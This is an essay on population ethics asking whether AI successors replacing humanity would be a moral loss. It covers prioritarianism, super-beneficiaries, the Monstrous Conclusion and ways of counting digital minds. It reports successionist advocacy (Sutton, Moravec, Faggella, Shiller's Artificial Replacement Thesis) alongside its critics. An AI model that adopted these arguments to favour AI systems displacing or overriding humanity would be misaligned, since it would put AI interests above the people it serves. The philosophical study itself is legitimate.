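# Would it be a moral loss if AI systems replaced humanity? Prioritarianism and other theories of value

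## The question and the ideas it depends on

Philosophers have long asked whether human extinction would be bad and, if so, why. In the usual version of the question, nobody is left to enjoy the universe after the last human dies. Work on artificial intelligence has added a version in which humans cease to exist, AI systems use the energy, land and materials that humans would have used, and the lives of those systems go very well. Here, "replacement" means this change, and "successors" means the AI systems that exist after it. The question is whether that future would be worse in itself than one in which humans continue, and what would be missing from it.

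The case assumes that the AI successors have excellent lives. This is a large assumption, because nobody knows whether an AI system can have a life that goes well or badly for it. But if the successors felt and wanted nothing, most theories of value would count replacement as a catastrophe and there would be little to discuss. If their lives are excellent, the theories imply different conclusions, sometimes ones that their own supporters reject.

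### Three possible losses

Somebody who recoils from replacement could have any of three losses in mind.

The most obvious loss is the harm to people alive during the change. A violent takeover would cut short more than eight billion lives, and nearly everyone counts that as terrible, including most people who think the world would be better without humans. The size of this loss depends on how the change happens. If AI systems instead persuaded everyone, by honest argument, to have no children, humanity would die out over about 120 years and nobody would die early. Some harm might still remain. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that people who knew humanity would soon go extinct would lose their attachment to much of what gives their lives value.

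Replacement also means that later human lives never happen. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion more people might live, assuming a stable population, hundred-year lifetimes and another ten million years on Earth. If an asteroid killed everyone, any happiness those people would have had would never occur. But if AI systems replaced humanity, they would use the same resources and have lives of their own, so whether the missing human lives are a net loss depends on whether other lives can make up for them.

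Another possible loss is the end of humanity as a group. When a language dies, many people feel that something has been lost, even if all its speakers lived to old age and raised healthy children who speak another language. One could similarly think that the end of humanity is bad beyond anything that happens, or fails to happen, to individual humans.

In a gentle version of the case, the last humans die old and content, and their successors are more numerous and better off than the humans who would otherwise have lived. If this outcome is still worse than humanity continuing, the reason can't be harm to the living or a shortage of happy lives. It must be the end of humanity as a group, or the absence of something other than happiness that only humans would have brought into the world.

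The philosopher Émile Torres classifies views about extinction using a related distinction between the process of going extinct and the state of being extinct. Equivalence views hold that extinction is only as bad as the suffering and early deaths involved in the process, so a painless and voluntary extinction would not be bad at all. Further-loss views hold that the state is bad too, for instance because good lives never occur or because nobody continues science and art. Pro-extinctionist views hold that the state would be better than humanity's continued existence, because life contains too much suffering or humans do too much damage to other species. Most pro-extinctionists still condemn killing anyone to bring about extinction. Torres holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications.

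Replacement is hard to fit into this scheme. Someone who judges outcomes only by total happiness holds a further-loss view if extinction leaves the universe empty, but may favour humanity's absence if flourishing successors fill it. Under some definitions, replacement might not even count as extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to cover any descendants of comparable moral status, biological or not. Settling the question by definition seems too easy, because using "human" more broadly would not restore anything valuable that is lost when *Homo sapiens* disappears.

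### The vocabulary of better and worse

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Philosophers disagree about what it consists of: pleasure and the absence of pain, the satisfaction of preferences, or a list of goods such as knowledge and friendship. Numbers help with comparisons whichever account is right. Let a life at 50 be better for its owner than a life at 30, and let 0 mark a life that is neither good nor bad for its owner. (The numerical examples from here to the end of the table are own working, with figures chosen for roundness.)

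An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than others. Most axiologies rank an outcome in which one person has a well-being of 50 above one in which the same person has a well-being of 30. But an axiology alone implies nothing about what people ought to do, so this ranking doesn't show that anyone may steal to bring about the better outcome.

Consequentialism is the view that what people ought to do depends only on how good the outcomes of their acts are. If theft leads to an outcome worth 50 and honesty to one worth 30, a consequentialist recommends theft, while someone who rejects consequentialism can accept both numbers and still refuse to steal. The difference between judging outcomes and judging acts matters a lot for replacement, because a person can think the AI successors' world would be better and also think it monstrous to bring it about.

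Welfarism is the view that the value of an outcome depends only on the welfare in it. If two worlds each have five people at a welfare level of 40, and the only difference is that one also has an ancient forest that nobody ever sees or misses, a welfarist has to call the two worlds equally good.

Welfarists still have to decide how to combine many people's welfare into one value, and their methods can rank outcomes differently when the number of people varies. For example, outcome A might have 10 people with a welfare level of 50 each, and outcome B might have 20 people with a welfare level of 30 each.

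| View | Rule | A | B | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Add up everyone's welfare | 500 | 600 | B |
| Average | Divide the total by the number of people | 50 | 30 | A |
| Critical-level, with the level at 25 | Subtract 25 from each person's welfare, then add up | 250 | 100 | A |

Defenders of the critical-level view think that an extra life improves the world only if its welfare is above some threshold, which they usually set higher than zero. If the threshold is 25, adding a person at 20 lowers the outcome's value by 5, even though that person's life is good for them. The threshold also affects how A and B rank. They tie at 400 each if it is 10, and B ranks higher if it is lower.

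The best-known form of utilitarianism combines consequentialism, welfarism and the total view. Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit of a given size adds more value the worse off its recipient is.

### Utility monsters and super-beneficiaries

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick objected to utilitarianism by imagining a "utility monster", a creature that gains far more welfare from any sacrifice than the people making the sacrifice lose. If only total welfare counts, everything should go to the monster, and humanity should let itself be eaten. One reply was that nobody can imagine such a creature. Derek Parfit, whose work shaped the modern study of population ethics, agreed that a life millions of times better than the best human life is hard to imagine. But he pointed out that we can imagine millions of ordinary good lives, and that enough of them would raise the same problem.

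Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that AI could turn the utility monster thought experiment into a practical problem. They find the word "monster" pejorative, so they use the term "super-beneficiaries" for beings that are "superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources". A super-beneficiary need not be ecstatic, as long as it gets much more welfare than a human does from the same energy or money.

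Copying is the simplest route. Anyone with the hardware can duplicate software exactly and almost instantly, whereas a human baby takes nine months to develop and many years to grow up. Population growth that would take humans centuries could happen within a fraction of one human lifetime. Each copy would probably also be cheap to maintain, since it would need no food or housing and have no ageing body. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, or 120 months of digital life for each month of human life (own working).

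Digital minds could also gain more welfare by experiencing time faster. Computer chips switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, and Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that digital minds could think at least thousands of times faster than people. Such a mind could experience thousands of years of life in one calendar year. The economist Robin Hanson, whom they cite, estimates that doubling a mind's speed would at first take nearly twice the hardware. If so, one mind at double speed would yield little more welfare per chip than two copies at the original speed. But speeding up a mind gives an existing individual a much longer subjective life without creating a new individual. That matters to anyone who cares about benefiting existing individuals and is indifferent to creating new ones.

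The argument about hedonic range, the span between the worst and best feelings a mind can have, is more speculative. Evolution shaped pleasure and pain to promote survival and reproduction, and an animal can lose far more in a few seconds than it can gain. A fire may end all its chances of reproducing, while no single meal improves them nearly as much. Natural selection would therefore probably have favored making agony more intense than delight. Engineers would not face this pressure, and might build minds whose best moments were as good as torture is bad, or better than anything a human brain can produce. They could also leave out boredom and tolerance, which dull human pleasures.

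Shulman and Bostrom list nine routes in all, including minds with strong preferences that are very easy to satisfy. Their conclusion can survive the failure of one route, but every route requires digital minds to have welfare. They assume that a suitably built AI could be conscious and don't argue for it.

Shulman and Bostrom add that if super-beneficiaries already existed, a simple utilitarian would have to conclude that humans should give them all resources and die once no longer useful. They do not recommend this. Others have gone further, including the philosopher Derek Shiller, who has defended replacing humanity with artificial beings.

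### Advocates and critics of AI succession

In September 2026, extinction by AI became a popular worry. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic among people who had just discovered that AI researchers routinely estimate its probability. Most people in that debate take for granted that extinction would be bad, but a much smaller number of people, some of them prominent, do not.

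The position is older than current AI. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1989 that he had "cheerfully" come to believe humans would be gone within a century or so, and that he had ideas for helping this happen. Critics also often quote Google co-founder Larry Page calling digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* notes that those words come second-hand, from the physicist Max Tegmark's recollection in *Life 3.0* of a conversation at a birthday party in 2015. More recently, the entrepreneur Daniel Faggella organised a symposium in New York on building a "worthy successor" to humanity. *The people who want AI to replace humanity* reports that when a former congressman told the room he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing, Faggella replied that this was probably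 the only room in the country where most people disagreed with the congressman.

Richard Sutton is the most eminent advocate who has set out his reasons at length. He is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that no government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power. He concludes that succession is inevitable, whether to AI or to "augmented humans". Because he includes augmented humans, he is not predicting replacement in the strict sense.

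This is a forecast, and it could be correct even if succession would be a disaster. Sutton has separate reasons for welcoming succession. He regards the move from things that reproduce to things that are designed as one of the great stages of the universe. He also thinks people can choose to see AIs as their offspring and be proud of them, and that humanity's record so far is poor. Patel objected that kinship is little reason to welcome a successor, since the Nazis were human too and nobody would want to hand power to a generation of them. Sutton added the condition that change should be voluntary. Sutton (2026), in *The future of AI*, a February talk, again called AI the "inevitable next big step" in the universe's development, and one to embrace.

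In an exchange that Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reproduces, a *Wall Street Journal* essayist asked Sutton if he would be at peace with AIs wiping humanity out. Sutton said he saw nothing sacred in human DNA, and that if humans really were "holding the universe back from being the best universe that it could", their end would be OK. His answer depends heavily on that condition, but he accepts humanity's end if it holds. His measure of the best universe, as far as he gives one, is how interesting it is, and he gives little weight to welfare.

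The most direct attack on such views in 2026, AI Frontiers' guest commentary *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), blames utilitarians inside AI companies and calls their influence an "insider threat". It is advocacy, and its evidence needs checking. It accurately quotes Shulman and Bostrom's sentence that total well-being would be much greater in a world of digital super-beneficiaries, and presents this as a sign that they are comfortable surrendering the future. In their paper, the sentence states what follows from popular accounts of well-being, and the next page argues for a compromise in which humans keep a small share of a vastly larger stock of resources. The essay mentions this compromise but dismisses it as a "terrarium".

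The essay's figures are less reliable. It credits Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, with estimates that about 10% of AI professionals accept human extinction because AI would be morally superior, and about 5% because AI would be fitter to survive. Critch's *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024) does not contain this breakdown. Critch, who opposes the attitude and calls it successionism, writes there that more than 1% of AI developers, and "maybe as high as 10%", seem to him okay with causing human extinction in the service of other goals. He bases this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, so it is an informed impression from one person's circle rather than a survey result. AI Frontiers's evidence for the influence of utilitarians is largely marriages, a shared house and ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently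 as possible. It concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction.

Another critic, Kulveit, argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that the risks of AI are painful to think about, and that believing replacement would be good relieves the pain. That may well be how the idea spreads, but a comforting belief can still be true, so the arguments for it need answering on their merits. Refuting utilitarianism would not be enough to answer them. Shulman and Bostrom maintain that most reasonable moral views are open to the utility-monster problem to some degree, because super-beneficiaries could have stronger claims than humans to scarce resources even if nobody's rights were violated.

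## How prioritarianism values outcomes when the population changes

Prioritarianism looks like a promising defence against the utility monster, because super-beneficiaries would be far better off than humans and their gains would count for less. Whether this is enough to resist the case for replacement depends on how fast the value of extra welfare falls as someone becomes better off, and on how many successors share the welfare. It also depends on how prioritarianism compares outcomes in which different people exist. Derek Parfit, who named the view, did not intend it for such comparisons.

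### Priority among a fixed set of people

Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1995) starts with a case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A parent has two children, one healthy and happy, the other suffering from a painful handicap. The family can move to a city where the second child could get special treatment, or to a suburb where the first child would flourish. Nagel stipulates that the healthy child would gain substantially more from the suburb than the other child would from the city. A utilitarian would therefore choose the suburb. But many people are somewhat inclined to choose the city, because the child who would benefit there is worse off.

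An egalitarian can explain this pull by saying that the city would narrow the gap between the children. Parfit offered another explanation, that helping people matters more when they are badly off, even if nobody else is better off. He called this the priority view, and most philosophers now call it prioritarianism.

The usual way to make the view precise is to pass each person's lifetime welfare, w, through a priority function, g, and then add up the results. The function always increases, so a benefit to anyone is always an improvement. It is also concave, which means that its slope gets flatter as welfare rises, so each extra unit of welfare adds less value than the one before. The square root is a simple example. Going from 0 to 1 adds one unit of value, but the next unit of value takes three units of welfare (from 1 to 4), and the one after that takes five (from 4 to 9). (The arithmetic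 with particular versions of g, from here to the end of the section, is own working.)

Suppose the suburb would raise the welfare of Nagel's healthy child from 64 to 80, while the city would raise the other child's from 16 to 25. The suburb produces more welfare, 16 units against 9. But if we value an outcome by adding the square roots of each child's welfare, the suburb adds about 0.94 and the city adds 1, so the city is slightly better. If the suburb raised the healthy child's welfare to 82 instead, it would add about 1.06 and be better than the city. So prioritarianism can favor the better-off child when the benefit to that child is large enough.

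Prioritarians give extra weight to welfare that goes to people who have less of it. This differs from the familiar point that money does more for the poor than for the rich, which utilitarians accept because a poor person gets more welfare from the same money. Prioritarians apply the extra weight to the welfare itself, after counting everything that money can do for people.

Any concave g satisfies the Pigou-Dalton principle, which economists have long used to study inequality. Under this principle, an outcome improves when a fixed amount of welfare moves from a better-off person to a worse-off one, as long as the two don't swap places. If one person has 100 and another has 0, moving 36 units leaves them with 64 and 36. Total welfare stays at 100, but the sum of the square roots rises from 10 to 14.

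Most prioritarians also accept transfers in which the worse-off person gains somewhat less than the better-off person loses. In *The Monstrous Conclusion*, Stroppa gives the example of taking 101 units from someone with 1,000 to give 100 to someone with 10. He thinks a person who approved of a perfect transfer but rejected this one because of the single lost unit would be a prioritarian in name only.

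Prioritarians and egalitarians often recommend the same transfers, but for different reasons. Parfit's *Another Defence of the Priority View* (2012) discusses Jill, who might live only to 40. For a prioritarian, the reason to give her more years is that dying at 40 would leave her at a low absolute level, and this reason gets no stronger if other people live longer. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (2023) sets out a common egalitarian measure, on which the badness of inequality is the sum of the welfare gaps between every pair of people. If three people have welfare levels of 10, 10 and 40, the gaps add up to 60, and raising the luckiest person to 50 increases the total to 80. An egalitarian who uses this measure therefore counts the added inequality against that improvement, but a prioritarian has no such objection.

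The same disagreement would arise if humans created a few enormously happy AI systems and lived alongside them. An egalitarian could object to the gap in well-being, while a prioritarian could object only if the humans became worse off in absolute terms. After replacement, even the egalitarian objection would be weak, because the successors could all be equally well off and the only humans to compare them with would be those of the past.

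### Extending the view to different populations

Parfit concluded his 2012 article by saying that the prioritarian principles he had considered do not apply when different people would exist in the different outcomes, and that for those cases "we need other principles". Francis (2022), in *The Welfare Diffusion Objection to Prioritarianism*, takes this limit seriously as one possible way for prioritarians to avoid the objection. The principles would not apply to replacement, because the later humans in one future and the successors in the other are different individuals. On Parfit's view, then, prioritarianism alone does not imply that replacement is better or worse.

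To extend prioritarianism to populations of different sizes, we have to decide how good a life must be before it adds value to an outcome. This decision doesn't affect the ranking when the same people exist in both outcomes. With the same ten people in each, for example, adding 5 to everybody's g raises the value of both outcomes by 50. But if one outcome has ten people and the other has twenty, the same addition raises the value of the larger population by 50 more, which can change the ranking.

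Total prioritarianism sets that point at 0:

Value = sum of g(w), with g(0) = 0

Every life worth living then improves the outcome, and every life with welfare below zero makes it worse. Mogensen points out that a life below zero worsens the outcome more than a life equally far above zero improves it, because g is steeper at lower levels of welfare. With g = ln(1+w), where ln is the natural logarithm, a life at 0.5 adds 0.41 and a life at −0.5 subtracts 0.69. Total prioritarians should therefore be more pessimistic about a future of mixed joy and misery than people who just add up welfare. The extra weight on bad lives doesn't count against the successors as long as all of them have good lives.

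Critical-level prioritarianism sets a higher bar, c:

Value = sum of [g(w) − g(c)]

If g is the square root and c is 25, then g(c) is 5. A life at 36 adds 1 to the value of the outcome, while a life at 16 takes away 1.

### The Repugnant Conclusion

The best-known problem for adding up welfare across different populations is Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. This is the claim that for any population of at least ten billion people, all with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even though everyone in it has a life barely worth living. The total view implies this because enough tiny amounts of welfare add up to any total.

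Total prioritarianism makes the problem worse. Compare a million people at welfare 100 with a larger population at 0.01 each. On the total view, the larger population needs more than ten billion people to be better. If we instead add up the square roots of people's welfare, each person at 100 contributes 10 and each person at 0.01 contributes 0.1, so the larger population needs only more than 100 million people. At that size, it has about a hundredth of the smaller population's total welfare.

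A critical level above 0.01 avoids this result because the barely good lives then subtract value. But Francis notes that on critical-level views, a large number of lives worth living can be worse than a smaller number of lives worth less than nothing.

Some philosophers would rather accept the Repugnant Conclusion than this consequence, and Francis reports that there is no longer a near-consensus against the Repugnant Conclusion. Many arguments for it move from excellent lives to barely good ones through a long series of small steps. Broome (2025) argues in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy* that such spectrum arguments are sometimes invalid. Even if he is right, total prioritarianism still implies the Repugnant Conclusion, because it follows directly from the theory's formula.

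### Welfare diffusion

Francis describes an objection related to the Repugnant Conclusion that doesn't require vast numbers of people or lives with almost nothing in them. Prioritarians prefer an outcome with ten people at welfare 49 each to one with five people at 100 and five at 0, even though total welfare is slightly lower (490 against 500). If each person's welfare is valued at its square root, the outcomes are worth 70 and 50. This preference is plausible, since half the people in the second outcome have a welfare of 0.

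Suppose that those five people at 0 never exist. The values are still 70 and 50, because a life at 0 adds nothing. But in the smaller population nobody is badly off, everyone is equal and has about twice as much welfare as anyone in the larger population, and total welfare is higher. It seems strange to prefer the larger population out of concern for the worse off. The philosopher Ingmar Persson uses the phrase "the desirability of welfare diffusion" for the idea that a smaller amount of welfare can be better when it is spread over more people.

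Prioritarians can reply that they don't have to add the square roots. If they average them instead, the population of five scores 10 and the population of ten scores 7. They can also deny that creating people benefits those people in a way that makes the world better. Or they can follow Parfit and refuse to use prioritarianism to compare outcomes with different populations.

Francis argues that this refusal is harder to maintain than it looks. Suppose that Ann's welfare is 100 and Bob's is barely above 0. Prioritarians must think it would be better if Ann had 50 and Bob had very slightly less than 50. But it seems at least as good for Ann to have 100 and Bob never to exist, since she would then have more welfare than the two of them together and be better off than either. If so, Ann alone at 100 is better than Ann at 100 with Bob barely above 0, which means that adding Bob makes the world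 worse even though he is glad to be alive and harms nobody.

An egalitarian can accept this, because Bob's arrival creates inequality. A prioritarian can't give that reason, because on their view only absolute levels matter, and Bob's life is above zero. Francis concludes that prioritarians should keep the principle that adding good lives does not make things worse. They must then give up the judgment that Ann alone is at least as good as the two people at about 50, so they can't rule out welfare diffusion.

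Critical-level prioritarians think that adding a barely good life can make things worse, so this argument doesn't apply to them. A critical level of 25 even reverses the original case. The ten people at 49 now contribute 2 each, for a total of 20, while the five at 100 contribute 5 each, for a total of 25. But the problem returns at higher welfare levels. Ten people at 4,900 score 650 and five people at 10,000 score 475, although the five have more welfare in total. Francis shows that the problem is general, because critical-level prioritarians still accept that adding excellent lives doesn't make things worse, which is enough to rebuild the argument with larger numbers. This matters for replacement because the successors are far above any plausible critical level.

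Parfit had another defence, which Francis calls the quarantine strategy. Philosophers struggle to rank worlds with infinite amounts of happiness and suffering, but they remain confident in their theories about finite amounts. Perhaps problems comparing different populations should likewise not count against a theory that works well for fixed ones. Francis replies that the analogy would work if every theory had the same problems, but the total view does not imply that welfare diffusion is desirable. That seems right, but prioritarianism has more plausible implications in some other cases. For instance, the total view treats creating one person with welfare of −50 and another with welfare of 50 as neutral, while total prioritarianism implies that it makes the world worse.

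People may not have clear intuitions about "49 units of welfare", so Francis suggests measuring welfare in years of good life. The comparison is then between ten people who get 49 good years each and five who get 100, and it still seems fairly natural to judge the outcome with five people at least as good. He also thinks that many prioritarians would rather raise two people from 1 to 20 than one from 20 to 100. If adding good lives never makes things worse, these prioritarians must accept that thirty billion people at 20 would not be worse than ten billion at 100. Francis finds this hard to believe, though he grants that every theory that ranks populations consistently implies something hard to believe.

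Welfare diffusion can make prioritarians more favourable to replacement than utilitarians are. If ten successors with a welfare of 49 each replaced five humans with a welfare of 100 each, total welfare would fall from 500 to 490, and a total utilitarian would regret the change. A total prioritarian who valued each life at the square root of its welfare would count it as an improvement, because total value would rise from 50 to 70.

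### The Monstrous Conclusion

Many moderately happy AI successors could outweigh humans, and so could a single successor with an astronomically good life. Stroppa uses the term "Monstrous Conclusion" for the claim that, for any population, there is a better population consisting of just one individual. This claim implies that one sufficiently happy being, alone in the universe, would be better than a hundred billion people with deep friendships, absorbing projects and no pain.

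Unlike Nozick's utility monster, Stroppa's harms nobody, because nobody else ever exists in its world. For the same reason, it can't be in an unequal relationship with anybody, so objections based on harm or inequality don't apply to the Monstrous Conclusion. Stroppa finds that the conclusion follows from the total view, the average view, critical-level views and several others. It also follows from total prioritarianism if g is the square root or the logarithm. Both functions rise more and more slowly but without limit, so a single life can reach any value if its welfare is high enough.

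One way to avoid this problem is to assume that no life can be better than some maximum. Stroppa doesn't rule this out, but he thinks a theory of population ethics should work even if the assumption is false. The monster's life might not even need unimaginable ecstasy, because on some accounts of welfare, a pleasant life can reach any level if it lasts long enough.

His own proposal, Asymptotic Prioritarianism, puts the limit on value instead of welfare. The function g keeps rising as an individual gets happier, but it approaches an upper bound without reaching it. For example, g = w/(1+w) has an upper bound of 1 and gives 0.5 at a welfare of 1, 0.9 at 9 and 0.99 at 99. Two people at a welfare of 1 have a combined value of 1, so they are worth more than any single being, however happy.

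The drawback becomes clear when the monster and an ordinary person compete for a benefit. Every serious version of prioritarianism already lets some small gains to a worse-off person outweigh much larger gains to a better-off one. With square roots, raising someone's welfare from 1 to 4 adds one unit of value, while someone at 1,000,000 must gain 2,001 units of welfare to add as much. The required gain grows without limit as the better-off person's starting welfare rises. Stroppa calls this the Trade-off Condition and finds it troubling, but thinks prioritarians can't avoid it. Still, with square roots, a large enough benefit to the better-off person always outweighs the benefit to the worse-off one.

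Under Asymptotic Prioritarianism, there may be no benefit to a better-off person large enough to outweigh a given benefit to someone worse off. With g = w/(1+w), raising someone from 1 to 2 adds about 0.17. A person at 9 already contributes 0.9 and can never reach 1, so even a billion more units of welfare for that person would add less than 0.1. Stroppa calls the general principle the Absolute Priority Condition. For any benefit to any person, there is some higher level of welfare at which no benefit of any size would matter as much. He makes it sound more attractive by asking whether we need to know how much happier Scrooge McDuck could become before giving a meal to a hungry child. But the condition is much harder to accept for trivial benefits, which it also covers, such as a slightly nicer lunch for someone already doing well.

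Stroppa argues that anyone who rejects the Monstrous Conclusion has to accept something close to it. The argument starts with a population so miserable that it is worse than some monster. Its members' lives improve in small steps until no monster is better than the population, and after every step the monster gets an enormous boost. Since the population starts out worse than the monster and ends up at least as good, at some point a small improvement to one ordinary life must have mattered at least as much as the enormous boost. The boosts can be arbitrarily large, so some form of absolute priority seems unavoidable.

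Other theories reach this result in less attractive ways. Sufficientarians, who give absolute priority to people below some threshold of having enough, can prefer many people with enough to a single monster. But they then have to treat two people with almost the same welfare very differently if the threshold falls between them. The mathematician Marcus Pivato has developed theories that weight a person's welfare by its rank in the whole population. To decide how much a new life is worth under these theories, one would need to know how well off everybody else is, including people on distant planets and in ancient Egypt.

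Asymptotic Prioritarianism can take either of the forms above. If it simply adds up the values, it still implies the Repugnant Conclusion, and with fewer people than the total view requires. With a critical level, it avoids both conclusions, but it has the usual problems with lives just below that level. Stroppa doesn't endorse any of these combinations.

### One vast mind and a crowd

The table compares three outcomes under different versions of total prioritarianism (own working). In the first, 100 humans each have a welfare of 1. In the second, a single successor has a welfare of 100,000. In the third, 1,000 successors each have a welfare of 100, which gives the same total as the second.

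| Priority function | 100 humans at 1 | One successor at 100,000 | 1,000 successors at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No priority, g = w | 100 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| g = √w | 100 | 316 | 10,000 |
| g = ln(1+w) | 69 | 11.5 | 4,615 |
| g = w/(1+w) | 50 | About 1 | 990 |

With square roots, a single successor with a thousand times the humans' total welfare counts for only about three times as much as the humans. With the logarithm, it counts for less than they do. The logarithm still allows the Monstrous Conclusion, but a single successor would need a welfare of more than 10³⁰ to outweigh these 100 humans. With the bounded function, no amount of welfare would be enough.

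The crowd has a higher total value than the humans in every row, so an argument for replacement doesn't need a monster. Because g always increases, each member of the crowd, at 100, contributes more than a human at 1 whatever the function's shape, and there are ten times as many of them. This holds as long as g applies to each individual's welfare and not to the combined welfare of a group.

The single successor's result depends heavily on how soon g levels off. The function w/(100+w) also has an upper bound of 1, but approaches it much more slowly. The successor now narrowly wins, scoring about 0.999 to the 100 humans' 0.990. Two hundred humans at 1 would score about 1.98, which is more than any single being can score. An upper bound guarantees that some number of humans is enough to outweigh one vast mind, but that number might be two or several billion.

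A welfare of 100,000 is also less far-fetched than it sounds. On Francis's scale, it is equivalent to 100,000 years of good life. If a digital mind ran a thousand times faster than a human brain, as Shulman and Bostrom think likely, it could experience 100,000 years in a single calendar century.

### Counting digital minds

A prioritarian has to know how many subjects an AI civilisation contains, because it makes a large difference whether 100,000 units of welfare belong to one mind or to a thousand. Someone who only adds up welfare would value both cases equally. Counting humans is easy because each brain normally goes with one person, but AI systems have no similarly convenient unit to count.

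In *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, Shiller (2025) examines a problem raised by how companies run language models today. A cluster of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, often works on many chat responses at once and interweaves their computations. Suppose the computation behind one response would be conscious if it ran alone. Drawing on debates about personal identity, Shiller describes two possible answers to what happens when the cluster mixes it with the others: there might be many interwoven minds in the cluster, or at most one. He considers both positions coherent and sees no clear way to choose between them.

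Suppose a cluster handles 1,000 responses at once and contains 100,000 units of welfare in total, whether it is 1,000 minds or one. The last two columns of the table correspond to these two answers. With square roots, the cluster is worth 10,000 if it is 1,000 minds and 316 if it is one. With g = w/(1+w), it is worth nearly 1,000 times as much if it is 1,000 minds as if it is one.

A similar problem arises over time. Suppose that an AI system has 10,000 short conversations and gets 0.01 units of welfare from each. If one subject lives through all of them, its lifetime welfare is 100, and if the value of a life is the square root of its welfare, it contributes 10. If each conversation is a separate subject, each contributes 0.1 and together they contribute 1,000. A total prioritarian would have to count the system as a hundred times more valuable merely because its memory didn't carry over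 between conversations. Software engineers could bring about this form of welfare diffusion by changing a setting.

Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, attempts a forecast. He lists several ways to measure scale: the number of distinct individuals, the amount of computation, the welfare at stake, or the effect on society. He mainly counts individuals, and identifies them by the role they play for a user. If one model on one cluster provides a hundred people with virtual friends, he counts a hundred digital minds. This practical choice makes forecasting possible, but it leaves the question about GPU clusters open.

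His criteria for a digital mind are also practical. He looks for stable goals, a coherent personality, general intelligence, and the ability to learn, grow, and act in a complex environment. A system needs several of these traits, but not all. He considers systems that have them the natural candidates for consciousness and welfare, but does not claim that they have either.

Shiller bases one set of forecasts on the likely demand for products such as virtual friends, assistants and game characters. The median forecast is about 5 million digital minds in 2030 and 250 million in 2035, and the upper end of the range for 2035 is about 20 billion, more than twice the present human population. Another set is based on the supply of computing power. In an optimistic scenario for chip production, 0.1% of the computing power available in 2035 would support about 14 billion digital minds. This calculation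 uses Llama-2 7B, a small language model from 2023, as its benchmark for how much computing power a mind needs. If minds needed much more, there would be far fewer of them.

In these forecasts, human demand limits the number of digital minds more than the supply of chips does, because people only want so many virtual friends. That limit would disappear after replacement, when the successors would run the chips for themselves. If all the computing power in the optimistic scenario went to digital minds, rather than a thousandth of it, the figure for 2035 would be about 14 trillion (own working). This is not a prediction, but it suggests that an AI civilisation could easily contain a great many subjects if each running system counts as one.

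A prioritarian would still need to know more than the number of systems. Shiller expects that the most numerous kinds, such as participants in simulations, will often exist only briefly or from time to time, and he estimates that even a virtual friend would be active for just six hours a week. When he weights the systems by their hours of activity and by how fully they meet his criteria, the ranking of the kinds changes considerably. A prioritarian would also need to know how much welfare each subject has over its whole life, and a system can meet all of Shiller's criteria without having any welfare.

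## The argument that replacement would be an improvement

The argument for replacement is that, if the successors do have excellent lives, the energy, land and materials that sustain humans would yield far more welfare if they sustained AI systems instead. According to *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Hans Moravec suggested in 1988, and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in 1994, that artificial successors might be desirable. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) developed a full argument, with premises that a critic can reject one at a time.

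### Shiller's case for engineering our extinction

Shiller assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally. These minds could fall in love, write novels and enjoy mathematics. He thinks consciousness is probably the most controversial part of this assumption. He doesn't claim to prove it, but he sketches an argument in a footnote. If interactions between neurons control what we do, and engineers can copy what neurons do, then engineers should be able to build creatures that act just as we do. It would then be hard to deny that those creatures have experiences.

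Shiller also assumes that designers could fairly easily leave out the worst human traits. Evolution shaped us to survive and reproduce, whether or not we enjoyed it. We age and fall ill, want things we can't have, and treat each other cruelly. He thinks we needn't pass these traits on to minds designed from scratch.

Shiller bases the moral premise on a principle that few people would reject, which he calls the Future Nonmaleficence Principle. We shouldn't make ourselves better off by doing far greater harm to future generations, even if our choice also changes who will be born. For example, it would be wrong to keep heating the planet for profit, even if the people who suffer would never have existed under a different policy. He argues that anyone who accepts this principle should also accept the Future Beneficence Principle, that we should greatly improve the welfare of future generations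 when doing so requires a comparatively small sacrifice from us, again even if different individuals will exist as a result.

One objection is that harming people is worse than failing to benefit them. Shiller answers that this distinction applies only when we raise or lower the welfare of particular people, and choices about the far future usually determine which people exist. A duty not to lower future welfare must therefore be a duty not to choose the future with less welfare. If there are only two futures to choose between, this is the same as a duty to choose the one with more. He adds that nearly every large policy harms some future people and benefits others, so hardly any policy would be permissible if only the harms counted.

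A critic could still say that we must avoid making the future worse than it is on course to be, without having to improve it. Shiller answers that the future has no clear course of its own when so much depends on what we decide. This is less convincing for replacement than for most choices, because the fairly obvious default is that people carry on having children.

Shiller derives the Artificial Replacement Thesis from these premises. The thesis is that once we can design creatures whose lives are significantly better than ours and who use resources more efficiently, we should engineer humanity's extinction and give them the resources. He rules out force and suicide. Humanity would die out because people had artificial offspring instead of biological ones, or because each generation was much smaller than the last. He calls this "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species", but leaves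 open whether it is a duty and doesn't want to bar anyone from having children.

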